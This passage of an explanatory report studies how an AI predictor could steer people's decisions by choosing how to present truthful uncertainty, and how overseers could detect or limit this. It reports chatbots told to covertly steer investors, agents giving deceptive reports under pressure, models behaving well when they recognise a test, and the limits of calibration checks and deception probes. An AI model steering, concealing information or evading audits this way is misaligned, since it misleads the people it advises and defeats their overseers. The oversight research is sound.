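| *No advice* | *63.7%* | *63.7%* |

The neutral chatbot reduced good choices by 29 percentage points compared with no advice. However, a better baseline for measuring steering is an honest report of what the system could work out. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to identify the better provider for 1,000 investment amounts, it was right 99% of the time, so an honest chatbot would have recommended the better provider to almost everyone. Compared with investors who did receive that recommendation, the reduction in good choices was 53 points.

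Telling investors about the bank's interest made no significant difference. The chatbots were significantly more persuasive than lay advisers in both directions. Their advantage over professionals was less certain because that comparison was exploratory and included only 200 investors. Investors who could choose well without help were also vulnerable. Among those for whom provider B was better, 88% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted provider A.

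The stakes were small. The fees and the average return imply that choosing the wrong provider cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average. People might check the advice more carefully before investing their pensions.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from true statements. The chatbot had instructions to "subtly steer" undecided investors and never reveal its commitment to a provider, but it was not forbidden to say false things. In 90.8% of the chatbot conversations, the advice included an argument about fees. The chatbot could mislead someone who invests 100 per period by truthfully saying that provider A has the lower order commission while ignoring the larger management fee, or by falsely saying that provider A will leave them better off.

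Greubel and colleagues classified the arguments by topic and did not record whether they were true. Across human and AI advisers, the success rate was 35 points higher when the adviser made a clear recommendation. A clear recommendation of the dominated provider as the better choice is false, so the experiment cannot show how well the chatbot would have done if limited to truthful messages.

The advice was not about uncertainty either. The index could rise or fall, but this did not affect which provider was better. The experiment shows that an AI system with an assigned goal can change choices on a large scale, but not that it can do so by choosing how to present a probability.

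### When the uncertainty display itself changes

Two other studies from 2026 deal with uncertainty more directly. One of them, *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that uncertainty displays are strategic signals. In its framework, the interface sets the signals, users decide whether to accept or verify the AI's output, and the consequences shape how they respond later. In a pilot of this approach with 180 participants, users verified outputs more often and accepted wrong ones without checking far less often.

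The pilot used uncertainty signals to protect people, but a predictor could also get its recommendations accepted by choosing signals that discourage checking. Because the pilot's approach combines signals with consequences over repeated decisions, its success does not show how much the signals contributed on their own.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that the granularity of the uncertainty shown with a language model's output also affects how people use and verify that output. Like the loan experiment, in which specialists made better decisions with one cut-off than with others, this study is about how people respond to displays.

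None of these studies let an AI system choose among risk bands, set widths, intervals or summaries to change a person's decision. The nearest evidence is that people respond to differences in format, and that language models can select misleading statements when their training or instructions favour it. These findings make steering through format plausible, but they don't show how often it happens or how large its effect would be.

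A direct test would give an AI system exact forecasts and several truthful formats for presenting them, and reward it according to how people acted. Some participants would see the format the system chose and others would see the exact forecasts. The difference between their decisions would measure the steering. The researchers would need to tell only some participants the system's rule for choosing formats, because the clinic's limit of 70 treatments holds only for a doctor who knows the rule.

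## How an overseer could detect steering

The predictor that gets 70 patients treated passes a calibration check, so an overseer needs other evidence of steering. Examples are reports that omit relevant information the predictor has, or a format that changes with the reader.

### Measuring the missing information

The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability, so lower scores are better. If the predictor reports "40%", a patient who is ill contributes (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, and one who is healthy contributes 0.4², or 0.16. The table gives the clinic's expected scores, treating each label as a probability equal to its group's average risk.

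| What the predictor reports | Brier score | Doctor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact forecasts | 0.165 | 6 |
| "38%" for all patients at 30% or 50%, exact forecasts for the rest | 0.170 | 4 |
| "Low" and "high", divided at 50% | 0.178 | 6 |
| "40%" for 70 patients, "10%" for 30 | 0.195 | 0 |
| "31%" for everyone | 0.214 | 0 |

All five are calibrated, so they differ only in how they pool the exact forecasts. For calibrated reports, the gap between their score and the exact forecasts' score of 0.165 equals the average squared distance between the reports and the exact forecasts. An overseer who has the exact forecasts can calculate this gap without waiting to see who falls ill.

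An overseer can't detect steering from a score of 0.195 alone, because it could be the best anyone can do with an illness that is hard to predict. If the maker won't release the fine forecasts, the overseer can train an independent model on the same records as a benchmark. A model that could only separate patients at 50% or more from the rest would score 0.178, which is enough to show that the reports leave something out. But a model that scored 0.20 would make the steering predictor look good. Chance also matters, because with 100 patients the gap of 0.030 is only about twice its standard error. The overseer would need about 400 patients for the gap to be four times its standard error.

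The size of the gap is also a poor guide to harm. Reporting "38%" for the patients at 30% and 50% barely changes the score, but it lowers the doctor's gain by 2 because the patients at 50% go untreated. The "low" and "high" labels lose more information but don't lower this doctor's gain. An overseer who knows the doctor's threshold should also calculate the doctor's gain.

### Looking for differences behind the same message

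If the predictor has fully used a fact, that fact should not help predict outcomes among patients with the same report. Suppose the clinic's records show who has a fever, and that the patients with fever are exactly the 30 whose probability of illness is 50% or 80%. These 30 are among the 70 patients reported at "40%". On average, 18 of the 30 are ill (60%), compared with 10 of the other 40 (25%). The reported 40% is therefore correct for the group as a whole, but too low for patients with fever and too high for the rest.

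Computer scientists call a predictor multicalibrated if its reports are right on average within every group on a chosen list. For a group g and a report v, this means

E[Y | X is in g, f(X) = v] = v,

where Y is 1 if the patient is ill, X is the patient's record and f(X) is the report. In practice, the overseer allows a small error.

An overseer may need little information to detect steering. In Jain and Perchet's rain example, the honest forecast is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Anyone who recorded the previous day's weather could detect an expert who reports "60%" and "40%" instead, because among the days forecast at "60%", it would rain on 80% of those that followed rain and 20% of those that didn't.

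A predictor that has to be multicalibrated for fever can't steer the clinic's doctor. Every group of patients with fever has an average risk of at least 50%, and no group without fever averages above 30%, so the doctor treats the same 30 patients as with exact forecasts. If fever marked only the ten patients at 80%, the predictor could still pool the twenty at 50% with twenty of those at 30%, and the doctor would treat 50 patients.

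The test misses any information available to the predictor but not to the overseer, such as a pattern in a scan. Checking more facts helps, but it also produces false alarms. If the overseer checks 100 irrelevant facts at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to matter.

### Giving the predictor a different threshold

An overseer who can rerun the predictor can detect steering by keeping the patients the same and changing only what the predictor learns about the doctor's threshold. The fee-earning predictor adapts its reports to what it learns, while a predictor with an honest fixed format sends the same reports each time. This test doesn't require outcomes or fine-grained forecasts.

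| Threshold given to the predictor | Its reports | Treated | Treated on exact forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | "31%" for everyone | 100 | 60 |
| 40% | "40%" for 70 patients, "10%" for 30 | 70 | 30 |

A helpful predictor might divide its bands at each doctor's own threshold, so a change in the reports doesn't prove steering. Those bands would lead to 60 and 30 treatments, the same as exact forecasts, while the fee-earning predictor adds 40 treatments in both cases. The overseer could also keep the threshold fixed and change the fee, since a predictor that serves the doctor has no reason to respond to the fee.

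Neither version of the test works if the predictor receives no information about doctors or fees. For example, the maker might have fixed the bands at 30% years ago because most doctors have thresholds near 40%. A capable language model might also recognise the test and behave well during it.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, used a similar design to study language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software such as email and shopping sites. They created 477 versions of 257 tasks, each with an added pressure, such as a sponsor's preference or an order from someone who seemed to be in charge, and matched each version with one without the pressure. A separate language model compared the agent's report to the user with the record of its actions. Among the runs under pressure that this judge could classify, the share with a deceptive report ranged from 0% for Claude Opus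 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Those figures don't show how much deception the pressure caused, because the researchers did not subtract any deception in the matching runs. In a follow-up, they reran 24 tasks with an official-looking notice scheduled to arrive late. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave six deceptive reports, four of them in runs where the notice never arrived. An overseer should therefore run each version several times before attributing a difference in results to the change.

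The benchmark also detected mostly lies. Across the nine models, the judge could classify the deception in 414 runs, of which 343 contained an explicit false claim, 69 left out something important and two used evasive wording. Steering through format would be more like omission or evasion than lying.

### Randomising the format

The direct test proposed for AI systems also works as an audit if the overseer randomly gives doctors either the predictor's chosen format or exact forecasts. In the clinic, doctors given the chosen format would treat 70% of patients, and those given exact forecasts would treat 30%. With 50 patients in each group, that difference is more than four times its standard error, assuming the doctors behave alike. Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take about 4,000 patients per group.

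For this test, the overseer must control what doctors see, but doesn't need to know their thresholds or how they read a word such as "unlikely". The test can therefore detect effects of wording that the overseer couldn't calculate. Randomising doctors is better than randomising patients, because a doctor who sees both formats may work out how the bands relate to the exact figures.

The overseer must compare which patients receive treatment as well as how many, because steering can leave the total unchanged. Suppose 20 of the patients at 30% have insurance that pays a higher fee. The predictor could report "47%" for them and the ten patients at 80%, and "24%" for everyone else. Both figures are true averages to the nearest percentage point, and the doctor would treat 30 patients, the same number as with exact forecasts. But the 20 patients at 50% would go untreated, and the doctor's gain would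 fall from 6 to 2.

A randomised comparison can show that a format changes decisions, but not why the maker chose that format. The loan specialists who saw different cut-offs made different decisions even though nobody was trying to steer them.

### Asking for the same forecast in several ways

If a predictor gives a patient a 40% chance of illness in one report and a 70% chance of no illness in another, at least one figure is wrong. An overseer can find such conflicts without waiting for outcomes by asking for the same forecast in several formats.

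Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks of this kind to language models. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and a reworded question should get the same answer. They measured each conflict by the profit that a bettor could be sure of making against the forecaster. If p is the probability given to an event and q the probability given to its opposite, the measure is

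−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when p + q = 1. The clinic's conflicting reports, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.7, score 0.011, just above the failure threshold of 0.01.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the check on opposites for 58% of question pairs from prediction markets and the check on rewording for 56%. Those rates are dated, but they show that a forecaster can be inconsistent without trying to steer anyone. Less consistent forecasters also tended to have worse Brier scores.

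Passing a predictor that steers is a more serious mistake for the overseer than flagging one that doesn't. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers "50%" to every question passes several of the consistency checks. The clinic's steering predictor would also pass if it reported a 60% chance of no illness for everyone it gave a "40%" chance of illness. The checks catch a predictor that chooses the format case by case without keeping its answers consistent.

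The overseer could also take pairs of patients reported at "40%" and ask the predictor which of the two is more likely to be ill. If it chose correctly much more often than chance, that would show it has finer forecasts than it reports. The overseer would be wise to keep some of these questions secret, because Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting a forecaster's answers to pass certain checks did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks.

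### An audit of artificial uncertainty

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) presents an audit for a related abuse. Some institutions send a case for further review when their model is too uncertain to decide it. A dishonest lender could make its model appear uncertain about applicants it doesn't want, then discourage them with long reviews instead of openly refusing them. The model's most likely answer for each applicant stays the same, so an accuracy test would not detect the change.

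The audit looks for confidence that is too low for how often the model is right:

1. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes, preferably ones the lender hasn't seen.
2. The lender commits to one model, so that it can't swap in another, and runs it on every case.
3. The audit sorts the answers into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers.
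4. The auditor learns whether the gap in every bin is below a published limit.

A zero-knowledge proof covers the whole calculation. This cryptographic method shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, so the lender can't fake the result and the auditor learns nothing else about the model.

The researchers tested the audit on five tasks after making a model artificially unsure about some cases in each. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

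| Task | Cases affected | Average calibration error before and after | Error in the targeted bin | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 5.3% | 3.3 and 9.1 | 37.2 | 0.03 seconds |
| Objects in photographs | 1.0% | 6.6 and 18.2 | 58.5 | under 333 seconds |
| Age from photographs of faces | 22.9% | 6.7 and 17.3 | 32.9 | 333 seconds |
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 0.9 and 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.42 seconds |
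| Income above $50,000 | 8.4% | 1.1 and 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.73 seconds |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every task, while the error in the targeted bin was at least 9 points. The proofs are practical for the small models, but proving 1,000 reference cases for the face model would take almost four days.

The audit becomes unreliable if the reference cases include too few people from the affected group. Miscalibration can also have innocent causes, so Rabanser and colleagues say that a failed audit should lead to further investigation and is not by itself evidence of abuse.

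The clinic's steering predictor would pass this audit, because a report of "40%" amounts to 60% confidence that the patient is healthy, and 42 of the 70 patients are healthy. The cryptography might still help with the Brier score, since a maker could prove how well its fine forecasts performed without publishing them. But the proof shows only that the figures came from the model the maker committed to, and the maker could have built the pooling into that model.

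### Detectors inside the model

Researchers also try to detect deception from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier, on activations from honest and deceptive answers. Most of this work concerns false statements. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses detecting whether a model knowingly claims something false, partly because such examples should be easier to produce. A true report of "40%" contains no false claim for such a detector to find, even if the predictor chose that format to steer the decision-maker.

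The few results on omission suggest that probes detect it less reliably than fabrication. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in situations that gave it a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. Probes trained on such cases correctly classified 93% of fabrications and 77% of omissions. Probes trained on instructed deception detected only 39% of the spontaneous omissions. The labels were also uncertain, because the language model that assigned them sometimes counted an answer as an omission merely for leaving out a detail. This mistake would be a serious problem in a test for steering, because every coarse format leaves out details.

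Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained separate probes for 16 kinds of deception, including partial truth, evasion and concealment. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one (guessing gives 0.5). Across ten datasets, a general-purpose probe averaged 0.69 and the best single alternative 0.72. The best specialised probe for each dataset, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, averaged 0.80. When they generated test cases for each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds. The general-purpose probe also flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson who was supposed to protect the company.

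A probe with a high average score can also miss many cases. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims had an average score of 0.98, but it caught only 19% of the runs containing false claims when false alarms were limited to 1% of neutral conversation turns. Of the 39 deceptive runs, 37 involved false claims, so the test provides little evidence about detecting misleading truths.

It is often unclear what a probe has learned. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes and found that many tracked things such as whether the model was following instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise deceptive instructions did not rank actual lies consistently. Probes also transfer poorly between kinds of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), one probe scored 0.84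 on a game in which the model had to mislead the user about itself, but 0.13 when the model denied knowing something hazardous. Probes trained on each task's own data scored 0.94 or more on both, so the activations contained a usable signal.

*Did you lie?* (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models and found that they worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lie, but transferred poorly to lying that came from training. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can catch deception that a model never puts into words, but its tests of cases where the text shows no sign of deception use statements the model believes to be false. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that language models tend to treat factual accuracy as a sign of honesty, so having another model read the text doesn't solve the problem of misleading truths.

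An overseer could make steering easier to detect by asking questions that a steering predictor can't answer truthfully without revealing what it is doing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes questioning a model after an evaluation and checking its answers with a falsehood detector. The clinic's overseer could ask, "Is 40% your most precise estimate for this patient?" A steering predictor would have to answer no, refuse to answer, or say something false. The overseer could also train a probe on the predictor's activations to predict illness instead of deception. If the probe predicted illness much better than the predictor's reports did, the predictor probably had information that it wasn't reporting.

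### Innocent reasons for coarse reports

A predictor may report coarsely because it has no more precise information, because a rule protects patients' privacy, or because doctors find bands easier to use. Any of these reasons can produce a poor Brier score and visible differences among patients who receive the same message. The table compares these reasons with steering, using evidence that better tells them apart.

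| Reason for the coarse report | Fine forecasts score better than the reports | Reports change with the fee | Actions differ from those on the fine forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited knowledge | No | No | No |
| Privacy rule | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Helpful simplification | Yes | No | Possibly, towards the doctor's considered threshold |
| Steering by a predictor that adapts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
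| Steering by a rule fixed in advance | Yes | Only if the maker rewrites the rule | Yes |

The fine forecasts show that the predictor knew enough to be more precise. An independent model can't show this, because if the overseer's model beats the predictor by using fever, the predictor may never have received the temperature readings. Changing the fee distinguishes a predictor that adapts its steering to the fee from one that follows a privacy rule or simplifies to help the doctor.

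Rules fixed in advance are the hardest to judge, because the reports are the same whatever the reason for the rule. The overseer can ask for the maker's design records, or check whether the stated reason required that format. Suppose the maker says that, for privacy, every message must cover at least 30 patients. The "40%" and "10%" reports satisfy this rule, but so would reports of "60%" for the 30 patients at highest risk, "30%" for the next 30 and "10%" for the other 40. That format would give the doctor the full gain of 6, so privacy doesn't explain why the maker chose a format that gives a gain of 0.

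## What a decision-maker can do alone: sceptical reading and limited trust

A doctor who cannot audit the predictor can still choose how to read its reports. Suppose the predictor's maker earns a fee for each treatment, and the predictor reports a patient's risk as "between 10% and 80%". If the risk were 80%, an exact report would have persuaded the doctor to treat, and the maker would have earned its fee. The doctor can therefore suspect that the risk is low and read the range as 10%.

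The argument behind this reading is called unravelling, because it rules out vagueness one case at a time. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) traces it to Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

### How vague reports unravel

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. His report is a set of possibilities that must include the truth, and it can be exact or so wide that it conveys nothing. The buyer orders more when the product seems better, and the salesman's commission rises with the size of the order.

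Suppose quality runs from 0 to 5, each level is equally common, and every salesman stays silent. Buyers then assume the average, 2.5.

1. A salesman whose product is a 5 gains by proving it.
2. Silence can no longer come from a 5, so buyers lower their estimate of silent salesmen to 2, and a salesman with a 4 gains by proving it.
3. The same reasoning reaches 3, 2 and 1, until only a salesman with a 0 has nothing to gain by speaking.

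Milgrom concludes that if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect withholding, the buyer assumes that any withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

In the clinic, a sceptical doctor reads each vague message as the lowest risk it allows. Every true message about a patient at 30% must allow for 30%, so no true message can lead the doctor to treat that patient. The doctor will treat patients at 50% and 80% if given the exact figure or told "50% or more". The doctor then treats 30 patients and gains 6, instead of treating 60 and gaining 3 under the band "30% or more". If the maker profited from fewer treatments, the doctor would read each message as the highest risk it allows, and would again treat 30.

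The clinic differs from Milgrom's sale because the fee is the same for every treatment. If the doctor treats everyone reported at "30% or more", the predictor therefore earns nothing extra by separating the patients at 80% from those at 30%. All 60 patients then get the vague report, their average risk is 45%, and the doctor is right to treat them. Unravelling starts only if the doctor refuses to treat patients on vague reports. The predictor then reports the higher risks precisely, so only patients at 30% or less still get vague reports, and the refusal is also correct. Deversi and colleagues describe the sceptical belief as self-fulfilling.

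Who commits first matters for the same reason. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender does. If the maker has already committed to the two bands, a doctor who refuses to treat on "30% or more" gives up a gain of 3 and gets nothing in return. If the doctor commits first, for example with a written clinic policy to treat only when a report rules out risks below 40%, the maker's best response is a format that separates the 30 patients at 50% and 80%.

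### Where the argument can fail with an AI predictor

To read sceptically, the doctor must know which action the predictor favours. A fee per treatment makes this obvious, but a model trained on a mixture of billing, patient satisfaction and later health may favour treatment for some patients but not others. A wrong guess can do serious harm. If the maker wants fewer treatments and the doctor reads every range at its lowest point, the predictor can report "between 10% and 80%" for everyone, and the doctor will treat nobody.

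The doctor must also know that the predictor has a more precise forecast to report. A language model that writes "illness is possible" may not have one. Suppose the clinic's predictor has the exact risk for only a random half of the 60 patients at 30% or more, and for the rest has only that range. It can report the exact risk of the patients known to be at 50% and 80%, and give the 15 known to be at 30% the same vague report as the 30 uncertain ones. The resulting group of 45 has an average risk of exactly 40%, so the doctor gains nothing by treating them or by refusing to. If the predictor had been honest, the group would have contained only the 30 uncertain patients, and treating them would have been worth 1.5, which the doctor cannot recover by reading the reports differently.

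Sceptical reading also requires messages to be verifiably true, and a doctor cannot verify a forecast for one patient, because somebody at 30% and somebody at 50% can both turn out to be ill. If "between 30% and 80%" leads to no treatments, the predictor can switch to "40%" for 70 patients. This sounds precise and passes a calibration check, though none of the 70 has a fine forecast of 40%. A sceptic should ask for the lowest fine forecast behind the figure, which is 10%, but would need the predictor's records to check the answer.

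Finally, sceptical reading assumes that the predictor has no good reason to avoid precision. Software can easily print an exact figure, but a privacy rule may forbid it, and some readers use exact figures badly, as the loan specialists did. Deversi and colleagues add that an organisation may be vague to convey its own uncertainty, in which case demanding precision would make readers too confident. Vagueness is weaker evidence of bad news when it has an innocent explanation.

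### How sceptical people are

The argument also depends on readers following it through, and laboratory tests suggest that many do not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied a simple game in which senders disclosed favourable information to receivers and withheld unfavourable information. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

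In 2017, Deversi and colleagues studied vague messages in a laboratory experiment with 158 people in Munich. Each person was a sender or a receiver for 15 rounds, with a new random partner each time. The sender saw a number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and earned more the higher the receiver guessed. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess. In one version of the game, senders could disclose the exact number or stay silent. In the other, they could also send any range that included the number.

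Most senders found the profitable message without help. A sender with a 3 typically reported "3 to 5", and a sender with a 4 reported "4 to 5". A fully sceptical receiver would guess the bottom of the range, while one who ignored the sender's motive would guess the middle. The guesses clustered at those two points. Under the study's classification, 57% of receivers across both versions hardly ever guessed the middle, and the other 43% did so often enough to count as naive. When ranges were allowed, the average guess after a vague message or silence was 25% of the way up the range, but the true numbers averaged 13%.

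If the experiment's results carry over to doctors, some doctors are naive receivers and others are sceptical. A naive doctor would read "between 30% and 80%" as 55% and treat, while a sceptical one would read it as 30% and not treat. A maker that sells to many clinics could therefore profit from vague reports even if most doctors were sceptical.

Assuming the worst was not always correct either. When senders had to be exact or silent, those with a 0 or a 1 almost always stayed silent, but so did 60% of those with a 2, since naive receivers would guess higher than 2. The withheld numbers averaged 1.25, so the receivers' guess of about 1.65 was too high, but a guess of 0 would have been too low. The best guess after silence depends on how naive the sender expects receivers to be.

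Receivers improved with practice. Where ranges were allowed, their average guess fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, but it was still too high throughout. These receivers learned the true number after every round, whereas the clinic's doctor learns at best whether the patient was ill, which is much weaker evidence about the forecast. A doctor can make up for this by keeping separate records for vague reports. If the predictor is vague only about patients at 30%, about 9 of the first 30 such patients will be ill, compared with the 16 or 17 implied by the middle of the range.

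### Trusting an adviser only so far

Sceptical reading assumes true messages and a known motive. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, drop both assumptions. Their adviser, which they intend as a model of an AI system, reports its forecast truthfully with a known probability α. Otherwise it can send any message at all. The decision-maker chooses the rule for using reports that maximises

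α × (average payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that any messages could cause).

The second term models a misaligned adviser as an enemy that tries to do as much damage as possible. Few real predictors would do this, but a rule that protects the decision-maker against such an enemy also protects against an adviser with any other motive.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule always amounts to choosing a trust region, a connected set of forecasts that the decision-maker accepts at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the decision-maker acts on the forecast at the region's edge whose best action would do best if the report were true. When the question is whether one event will happen, the region is a range around the prior. With a trusted range of 20% to 60%, for example, the decision-maker treats a report of 90% as 60%. This limits how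 far a hostile adviser can push the action.

How wide the range should be depends on α. One of the paper's examples has an exact formula, which gives the figures below. In that example, the decision-maker can choose any action on a sliding scale, and their loss is the square of the error. The adviser's honest forecasts are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%.

| Probability that the adviser is truthful | Reports taken at face value |
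|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the adviser is at most 50% likely to be truthful, the decision-maker ignores it in any decision that depends on a single yes-or-no event. Suppose a truthful adviser would label half the patients "high" and half "low", and a hostile one can swap the labels. If the two kinds of adviser are equally likely, a label is as likely to be swapped as not, so it gives no information. If a hostile adviser is more likely, it can get the same result by swapping only some of the labels.

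With more than two possible outcomes, a less trustworthy adviser can still be useful. If three diagnoses are equally likely and the adviser knows the right one, a hostile adviser has to divide its false reports between two wrong answers, so the named diagnosis is the most likely one whenever α is above one third. Dworczak and Smolin show that the minimum α at which an adviser can be useful lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of possible outcomes. An adviser just above that minimum may help only with some decisions.

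They apply the idea to radiology. A doctor would use a model's middling probabilities of cancer as reported, but would treat a near-certain one as strong evidence that still needs support from another test or a second reader. By contrast, the best policy in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues automated the most confident cases. The policies differ because Agarwal and colleagues worked with calibrated predictions, for which a confident answer is usually right, while a trust region guards against an adviser that may be making up its confidence.

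### All or nothing in the clinic

The clinic's doctor has only two actions, and for two actions Dworczak and Smolin find that the best rule is to trust every report or none. If the predictor is truthful, following it is worth 6. A hostile predictor would do most damage by reporting high risks for the 70 patients at 10% and 30%, and low risks for the rest. Treating those 70 would lose 40 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.1 = 15. Ignoring the predictor means treating nobody, which is worth 0. The doctor should therefore follow the reports if

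6α − 15(1 − α) > 0, which means α > 15/21 = 5/7, or about 71%.

Partial trust doesn't help. A doctor who treated only after a report of "80%" would gain 4 instead of 6 from a truthful predictor, but a hostile predictor could report "80%" for all 70 wrong patients and still cause a loss of 15. Treating after only half of the high reports, chosen at random, would halve both the gain and the loss.

The paper's formula gives the same threshold. Let G be the total worth of treating every patient who should be treated, and L the total loss from treating every patient who should not. The adviser is worth following when

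α > max(L, G) / (L + G).

For this doctor G is 6 and L is 15, so the threshold is again 15/21. The numerator is the larger of the two because that determines what the doctor would do without a predictor. The colleague with a threshold of 20% would treat everyone, and so could lose more from being told not to.

| Doctor's threshold | Gain without the predictor | Gain if it is truthful | Gain if it is hostile | Truthfulness needed |
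|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 15 | −4 | 79% |
| 40% | 0 | 6 | −15 | 71% |
| 60% | 0 | 2 | −31 | 94% |

The same predictor can therefore deserve one doctor's trust but not another's. Honest advice would lead the doctor with the 60% threshold to treat only ten patients, so its benefit is small compared with the damage that false reports could do.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds whatever a misaligned predictor reports, including invented figures, vague ranges and pooled averages. If the predictor is truthful with 80% probability, a doctor who follows it gains at least 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 15 = 1.8 on average.

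This limits the harm from steering without preventing it. Above 5/7, the doctor takes every report at face value, so a predictor that reports "40%" for 70 patients still gets all 70 treated. Below 5/7, the doctor avoids steering by ignoring the predictor. That may be too cautious, because calibrated reports can never leave this doctor worse off than treating nobody, however the predictor pools them. A doctor who was sure the reports were calibrated should therefore follow them even if the maker was almost certainly steering. The 5/7 threshold is for a doctor who also has to worry about false numbers.

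Further knowledge can reduce how sure the doctor needs to be that the predictor is truthful. If the only danger is a fee for each treatment, a dishonest predictor would at worst get all 100 patients treated, for a loss of 9, and the doctor needs to be only 60% sure. Counting reports has the same effect. A doctor who knows that an honest predictor would put 30 patients at 40% or more can stop trusting a predictor once it puts more than 30 there. At worst, a hostile predictor could then get 30 patients at 10% treated, which also loses 9. Dworczak and Smolin do not allow for such counting, but they cite a related model by Fudenberg and Liang in which the decision-maker can hold the AI to the correct overall mix of actions.

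The rule assumes that the doctor knows how often an honest predictor would make each forecast, which past records may show. It also assumes that the doctor knows α, which is much harder to find out. A doctor who knew only that α was between 60% and 80% would not know whether it was above or below 5/7.

People seem to judge such probabilities poorly. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants decided over ten rounds whether to delegate decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about quality, participants delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Seeing each system's accuracy helped them avoid the bad ones, but even with full information they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Because the researchers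 controlled what participants saw, the study tests how well people set their level of trust, not how they read a deliberately vague report.

A doctor can also withhold information from the predictor. In Dworczak and Smolin's framework, it is never best to give the adviser the decision-maker's private information, including information about preferences. In the clinic, too, a fee-earning predictor takes less of the doctor's gain when it is unsure of the doctor's threshold. But a helpful predictor that doesn't know the threshold can't place its bands there, though it can still report exact figures.

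## Constraints an overseer can place on the predictor

A sceptical doctor can discount or ignore a predictor's reports, but cannot recover an exact forecast that the predictor never sent. An overseer with authority over the predictor can change what it sends. The clinic could require a fixed format, reward accuracy, keep information from the predictor, bring in a competitor, or set rules with penalties for breaking them.

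### Fixing the format in advance

The most direct constraint is to take the choice of format away from the predictor. The clinic could require an exact probability for every patient, or choose the bands itself. Using two bands, split at the doctor's threshold of 40%, would preserve the full gain of 6.

The clinic can also split the work between two programs. The predictor outputs its fine-grained forecast, and a short program that the hospital wrote converts it into a band. Staff can check a program that prints "high" for risks of 40% or more and "low" for the rest, but can't check a neural network's weights in the same way. The second program can store a different cutoff for each doctor, and doctors who misuse exact figures still get bands. The predictor doesn't need access to these settings.

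Someone still has to make a value judgement when setting each cutoff, and a single 40% cutoff for everyone would be worse for the colleague whose threshold is 20%.

The predictor can get around this arrangement by pooling patients before it reports its forecasts. If it reports "40%" as the fine-grained forecast for 70 patients, the hospital's program will label all 70 "high", and anyone inspecting that program will find nothing wrong. The overseer therefore has to use the audits already described to make sure that the predictor reports the most precise number it has.

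An overseer might instead limit how many different messages the predictor can use. Aybas and Turkel (2020), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study a sender restricted to k messages and show that a k-point version of the concave envelope gives the sender's best payoff. The clinic's predictor needs only two messages to get 70 patients treated, so a limit of two has no effect.

Limiting the number of messages can even hurt the doctor. With the stronger drug, which earns the maker two fees, the predictor does best with three messages: "60%" for 15 patients, "40%" for 45 and "10%" for the rest. The doctor gains 3 from the first group. If the overseer allows only two messages, the predictor goes back to saying "40%" for 70 patients. This cuts the maker's fees from 75 to 70, but it also eliminates the doctor's gain.

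### Paying for accuracy

An overseer can leave the format open and change what the predictor earns. Suppose a patient's risk is p and the predictor reports r. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The expected Brier score is lowest only when r equals p, which makes the score "strictly proper". A predictor rewarded only on its Brier score therefore does best by reporting every fine forecast exactly, and it gains nothing from influencing how many patients the doctor treats.

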